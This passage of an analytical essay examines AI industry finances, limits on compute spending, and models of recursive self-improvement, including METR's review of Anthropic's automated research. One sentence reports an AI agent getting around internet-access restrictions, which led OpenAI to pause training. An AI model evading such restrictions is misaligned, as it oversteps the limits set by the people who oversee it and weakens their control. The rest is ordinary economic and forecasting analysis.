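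Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence in favour of Altman's argument. The company earned $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports. A year earlier it had spent two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue. Now it spends 55 cents. (Auditors normally check only the full-year figures in such a filing, so the half-year ones are probably unaudited.)

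That doesn't show that the AI industry as a whole is paying for its own growth. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid a rival, and very fast growth is easier from a small base. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, when it had grown about 2.5-fold. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

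Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it can pay for now. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Those totals equal about 7 and 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company has $131 billion in hand, so it isn't close to running out of cash, but its plans only work if revenue keeps growing very fast.

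OpenAI's position is weaker, and its figures are less reliable because they come from unnamed people who have seen its accounts. In the third quarter, it had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. In February, OpenAI expected to use up only about $25 billion in 2026. It has reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, at a lower valuation.

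So investors are still paying for OpenAI's next step. They may be right to, since a fast-growing company can lose money for years and still repay them. But the tripling in 2027 is OpenAI's own forecast, and Altman has an obvious interest in persuading people to keep investing.

Until recently, the four big spenders could pay for AI from their other businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on capex, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Capex had grown 93% in a year, while operating cash had grown only 24%. If they had to pay for all future capex from operating cash, capex could grow no faster than that cash. If both grew 24% a year, purchases of compute would grow 1.8x a year and contribute about 62% as much to the pace of progress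 as they do now.

Even 24% could be hard to maintain. Google's advertising revenue from search and other channels grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and Amazon's online stores grew only 2%, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Google's growth slowed partly because the AI answers in its search engine have made searches less profitable. But cloud revenue more than doubled in a year at Google and rose 48% at Microsoft's Azure. Some of this revenue is money that AI developers raised from investors and spent on computing, so it isn't independent evidence that AI pays for itself.

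Companies have to borrow to spend more than they earn. The four and Oracle issued $218 billion of high-quality bonds in nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Weaker companies are finding it expensive to borrow. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, and the cost of insuring Oracle's and Alphabet's debt against default had reached a record, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. JM Financial compares such arrangements with the telecoms bust of 1999–2001, when suppliers had financed customers who then couldn't pay.

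The November sell-off happened even though demand for compute still exceeded supply. CoreWeave says it is largely sold out through 2027, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled. Lenders and shareholders were worried about whether today's customers could still pay in several years. This worry is a reason to expect growth to slow before demand shows any sign of weakening.

Companies can't cut back quickly, though. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including about $1.3 trillion in leases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. These contracts make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but they don't guarantee growth. They could even slow it, because a company that owes rent on half-empty buildings has less money for new ones.

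In the longer run, the size of the economy limits how much spending can grow. US GDP is about $32 trillion, and the four companies' capex is a little over 2% of that. If capex kept growing 77% a year while GDP grew 5%, it would reach 10% of US GDP around 2029 and all of it around 2033. World GDP is almost four times as large, but capex growing at that rate would equal it only two or three years later. If capex grew 28% a year instead, it would reach 10% of US GDP around 2033. The same limit applies to Anthropic's revenue. Even if it grew at the slower third-quarter rate of 45% a quarter, it would equal US GDP in about four years.

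Altman's claim covers only "the near future", so it could be right even if all of this is true. The limit would also move if AI made the economy grow much faster, but that would have to happen before the money runs out, and none of the revenue figures so far show it.

### When growth might slow

Forecasters expect different kinds of slowdown. Toby Ord's "appreciable slowing" from 2027 depends on reinforcement learning, so it could come while spending is still rising. Vladimir Nesov expects compute growth to slow about threefold after 2029–2032, once funding stops growing. His original estimate was 3.7-fold, which becomes 3.2-fold with Epoch AI's newer figure for price-performance.

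According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems accelerate research. Epoch AI is more confident about the inputs and says that the trends in training compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". But its own figures for chip sales and the largest data centres suggest that 5x growth in training compute would be difficult to maintain for that long.

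Investors have become less optimistic than either. On 11 November the fund manager Stephanie Link said that companies might spend $3–4 trillion on data centres by 2030, which she called still a lot of money, instead of the $7 trillion she and her colleagues had projected. Suppose the four companies do all the spending, starting from $730 billion in 2026 and reaching the total over 2027–2030. Their spending would have to grow about 38% a year to total $7 trillion, 13% to total $4 trillion and 1% to total $3 trillion. Other companies also build data centres, so the starting point should be higher and the growth even lower.

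By the pace rule, compute would then contribute 40% to 52% as much to progress as it did in 2026, compared with 73% if companies spent $7 trillion. An investor who says the chip boom isn't over and people who forecast an AI slowdown could therefore both be right, because spending would stay near its record while compute stopped growing rapidly. But one fund manager's remark is weak evidence of what companies will do.

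Spending could also turn out higher. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) cites estimates of up to $7 trillion in infrastructure spending by 2030, with revenue of up to $3.6 trillion to pay for it. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and says it can fund the necessary capital spending. Companies that fear losing to a rival may keep investing even after the expected profits become doubtful, as several did in autumn 2026.

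On this evidence, spending growth in 2027 seems more likely to slow than to reach 77% again. A complete stop seems unlikely, given the companies' guidance and commitments. Developers would feel much of the effect in 2028 or later, after the data centres now under construction open.

### Why a breakthrough is more likely before the slowdown

An expected slowdown pushes the late dates in forecasts of human-level AI even later, but leaves a large share of the total probability in the next few years.

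Suppose human-level AI requires an unknown amount of training compute, equally likely to fall within any of the six factors of ten between today's level and a million times more. If compute grows 5x a year, it covers 0.7 of a factor of ten annually, so each year has about a 12% chance of reaching the required amount. Four years of this growth give a 47% chance of success. If spending then stops growing and compute increases only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49x a year, the chance drops to about 3% a year. The next four years add only 12 percentage points, and covering the rest of the range takes more than 18 years from when spending stops growing.

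The slowdown lowered the chance of human-level AI arriving in each year after the first four, without raising it in those four. Someone who still expects human-level AI eventually should therefore think it unusually likely to arrive before growth slows, and should expect a long wait if it doesn't.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, gave a well-known version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He pointed out that developers were increasing compute by orders of magnitude much faster than better chips alone would allow, because they were spending more and more. That pace can't continue once AI takes up a noticeable part of the economy. He therefore thought the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI was unusually high during the scale-up and would fall afterwards if the scale-up hadn't produced it.

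The argument relies heavily on compute being what is missing. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had, the chance of reaching it depends more on how many researchers are looking and how many experiments they can run. Both might level off along with spending, but they wouldn't shrink to a quarter, as the yearly chance does when it falls from 12% to 3%. Algorithmic progress also spreads the chance more evenly over the years. If better methods triple effective compute every year, both before and after the slowdown, the yearly chance falls from 20% to 11% instead. The assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely is only a way of expressing ignorance. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a billion times more compute should put much less of the chance before 2030.

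Growth can also end by choice. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. A pause like this delays later steps by about as long as it lasts, or less if the company keeps adding chips. A lasting limit on how fast compute may grow would cause much more delay, because every later step would take longer. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down alone.

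## When AI systems do the research

Investors, chip makers and newly hired researchers have supplied most of the resources behind AI progress. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems also add to the research effort. Progress could then keep its pace, or even speed up, after spending stops growing.

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, people call it recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a demanding version, in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model. A single ratio determines whether progress in that situation speeds up or fades.

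### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

In Jones's equation, a technology's growth rate is

*g*_A = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a given set of chips can do, and let *E* be the number of AI researchers running on those chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A*, and letting *k* absorb the number of chips, gives

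*g*_A = *k* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

At fixed compute, the growth rate of software rises as software improves if *λ*/*β* is greater than one, and falls if it is less than one. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, 1.5 times as many.

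| AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, *λ*/*β* is 0.63 and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If it rises by half, *λ*/*β* is 1.7 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Those shrinking intervals add up to eight months, at which point the equation gives infinite progress. Physical limits would stop the acceleration before then, but nobody knows when.

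A high ratio of *λ* to *β* leads to runaway progress only if each advance also adds enough research effort. Bloom and colleagues' *β* of 0.2 for computer chips, with *λ* at one, gives a ratio of 5, far above the threshold. Chips didn't see runaway progress because better chips didn't add chip researchers in proportion.

Progress below the threshold can also be fast for a while. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and that the extra researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two at full automation. If the doubling time started at one month and the ratio were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down.

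The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but developers have to train a new model first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each cycle of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation took three months, progress could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could bring a larger gain than the last. Forethought thinks developers could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

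### How Forethought estimates the ratio

Human researchers have been improving software for decades, so their record gives an estimate of *λ*/*β* before AI systems take over. Forethought relies mainly on work by Epoch AI that compares how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
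| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles with many conditions | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for image recognition, whose 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both outcomes. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. For language models, Forethought cites only a preliminary analysis, in which the ratio was at least as high as in image recognition.

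Forethought then raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures don't count new abilities or improvements made after a model's main training. It next lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgments, and they change the estimate by as much as the measured differences between most of the fields. The final range is consistent with anything from progress that soon slows to progress that keeps accelerating.

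Estimates of the ratio also come from human researchers, and copies of one model may behave differently. If a thousand copies tend to have the same ideas, *λ* is lower for them than for a thousand people, and so is the ratio. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this happens. In the experiments he reviews, adding parallel agents solves many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He acknowledges there is little data so far.

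### Experiments need compute

Machine learning researchers discover much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. An estimate based only on the number of researchers therefore overstates their contribution, because some of the progress came from more powerful computers.

Suppose, as an approximation of OpenAI's growth, that staff grow 1.6x a year, compute for experiments grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x. If staff are the only research input, the ratio that decides whether progress accelerates on fixed chips is log 3 / log 1.6, or about 2.3. If research input is instead labour^*a* × compute^(1−*a*), the same growth rates give very different values for that ratio, depending on *a*.

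| Labour's exponent | Better software adds researchers only | Better software also makes experiments cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute doesn't matter) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two thirds | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| One half | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The last column describes Forethought's main answer to the objection. When better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a GPT-3-sized model, a fixed set of chips can run more experiments of that size. But if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments on the largest models, each experiment takes as much of the available hardware as before, and the middle column applies.

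Even the middle column assumes that additional labour always helps. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above one, enough labour can fully make up for missing compute, but if it is below one, compute limits research output however many researchers there are. The next table gives both inputs equal weight and keeps compute fixed.

| *σ* | Output with 10x the labour | With 1,000x | With 1,000,000x |
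|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 270x | 250,000x |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute were substitutes, so a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of compute. Their second model accounted for the larger experiments needed to improve the leading AI systems as those systems grow. In that model, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back even a huge workforce. Ten years of data from four companies isn't enough to choose between the two models.

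Forethought suggests that AI systems doing research would get more out of each experiment. They could catch bugs beforehand, stop unpromising runs early and work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. They could also predict the performance of large models from small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But small experiments are a poor guide to some of the most important ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a laboratory confined to small models would have underestimated it. Forethought also worries that each increase in compute may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, which would run out if the stock of chips stopped growing.

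### What the laboratories measure

By 2026, AI companies had begun publishing figures on how much research their systems do. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure counts tasks in which Claude takes the lead under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) reports that, in the same data, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously.

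How much automation speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. If Claude made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). As automation spreads, the remaining work increasingly limits the speed-up. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if half of a researcher's time originally went on work other than coding that can't be skipped, even infinitely fast coding would at most double the total amount of code.

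Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI, which is closer to the quantity in the pace rule. In its August risk report, the company said it had found no sustained doubling and didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

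On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the doubling threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The investor filing therefore isn't a measurement of a doubling that has already happened.

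*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

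METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI adds 0.8 years of progress to each calendar year, a little short of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. The evidence can't settle such a small difference because, according to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving rivals a roadmap.

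Employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose algorithms used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and compute the other half. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 2.8 times as fast. So even if the employees are right, 12 times the labour produces less than three times the algorithmic progress. Either labour runs into steep diminishing returns or people overestimate how much AI helps them, and probably both.

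By Naam's reading, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on the company's research tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. A project of ten such tasks in a row would succeed 22% of the time if any failure ruined it. This is too pessimistic, because real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but it shows why small failure rates matter when nobody is checking. Naam found no improvement in July over the average for the first seven months of the year, but the success rates OpenAI later published for tasks of two to eight hours rose sharply between March and October.

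All these figures come from laboratories measuring themselves, on tasks they chose. Even METR, an independent organisation, had to rely on Anthropic's data. Anthropic and OpenAI have mixed incentives, since rapid self-improvement attracts regulators as well as investors.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this on the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on OpenAI's research tasks, on diminishing returns to research, and on the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain the current pace. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, and thinks better AI may be necessary just to keep it from slowing. He still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

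In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loops are strengthening but aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the loop started at Naam's estimate and doubled in strength every year, it would reach that threshold in two to three and a half years, though nobody has measured how fast it is strengthening.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out acceleration, which depends on whether AI adds to the research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

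People who expect acceleration can now answer Naam with data he didn't have in September. The record ECI score among public models has risen steadily since late 2024, but METR also saw three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the public had used. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. AI was still mostly assisting people, and if assistance alone has nearly doubled the pace, systems that can run whole projects should increase it further.

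AI systems may not need great insight to advance AI research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that much of this research consists of tasks that take people a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that AI systems can now do them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a famous open problem three years later. He expects that the same combination of persistence and broad ability will uncover many easy improvements in AI.

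The comparison with mathematics is encouraging about ideas but less so about experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while testing a new training method may take a large training run. The argument therefore depends again on how well researchers can replace compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some critics of METR's findings attribute Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in compute spending. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli's argument about research compute suggests that the critics may be partly right.

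METR's result also fits a weak loop. In a weak loop, if AI tools suddenly give a company the equivalent of several times as many researchers, progress speeds up, then gradually slows as the research gets harder. A strong loop would keep multiplying the research effort, so the pace would hold or rise. One year of data, during which AI tools kept improving, isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### A model where the assumptions decide

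Economic models can make this disagreement precise, but they can't resolve it without measured parameters. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies international agreements to pause AI, using a model of progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress is

research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

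The exponent of one half is the research elasticity, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Compute doubles every six months, and research productivity rises tenfold over the whole period because better AI helps with the research. Gan sets the starting speed so that the transition takes 18 months, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The second half of the progress takes only about three of those months.

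Changing the assumptions while keeping the same starting speed gives very different results.

| | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity rises tenfold | 18 months | 32 months |
| Research productivity stays constant | 30 months | 81 months |

In this model, growth in compute shortens the transition about as much as AI's help with research does. With growing compute and productivity, raising the elasticity from one half to one shortens the transition to about 13 months, and lowering it to a quarter lengthens it to about 22. Since Gan assumes these parameters instead of estimating them, the 18-month result isn't evidence that progress will be that fast. The model also assumes that research speeds up at fixed compute, and Naam and Forethought are trying to determine whether it does.

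Growing compute also shortens the delay caused by devoting less compute to research. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory that halves the share of its compute devoted to research finishes the transition in 22.1 months instead of 18. It moves more slowly at first but has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

### What becomes of the pace rule

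The original argument treats resource growth as something that happens to AI from outside. Suppose instead that research input has two sources of growth, outside resources such as chips and staff, which grow at a rate *g*_X, and improvements in AI software itself. Let *s* be the strength of the loop, the percentage by which software eventually improves again because of the research that a 1% improvement makes possible. Full automation with no need for extra compute makes *s* equal to *λ*/*β*, while partial automation or a shortage of compute makes it smaller. As long as *s* is below one, software progress settles at

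*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*_X / (1 − *s*)

The loop therefore multiplies the pace that outside resources would produce alone.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1x |
| 0.2 | 1.25x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.8 | 5x |
| 1 or more | no steady pace; progress keeps accelerating |

Naam estimates that the loop raises the long-run pace of software progress by 11% to 25%. If the doubling METR found at Anthropic were permanent and caused by the loop, *s* would have to be at least 0.5.

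Below the threshold, the pace remains proportional to the growth of outside resources, so halving *g*_X still eventually halves the pace. But a strengthening loop could offset much of the effect of a slowdown in spending. If growth in outside resources fell by half while the loop strengthened from 0.1 to 0.5, software progress would settle at 90% of its former pace. Someone watching only the pace might conclude that spending no longer mattered, even though progress still depended on it completely. Software progress could accelerate without growth in outside resources only above the threshold, where the pace rule no longer gives a forecast.
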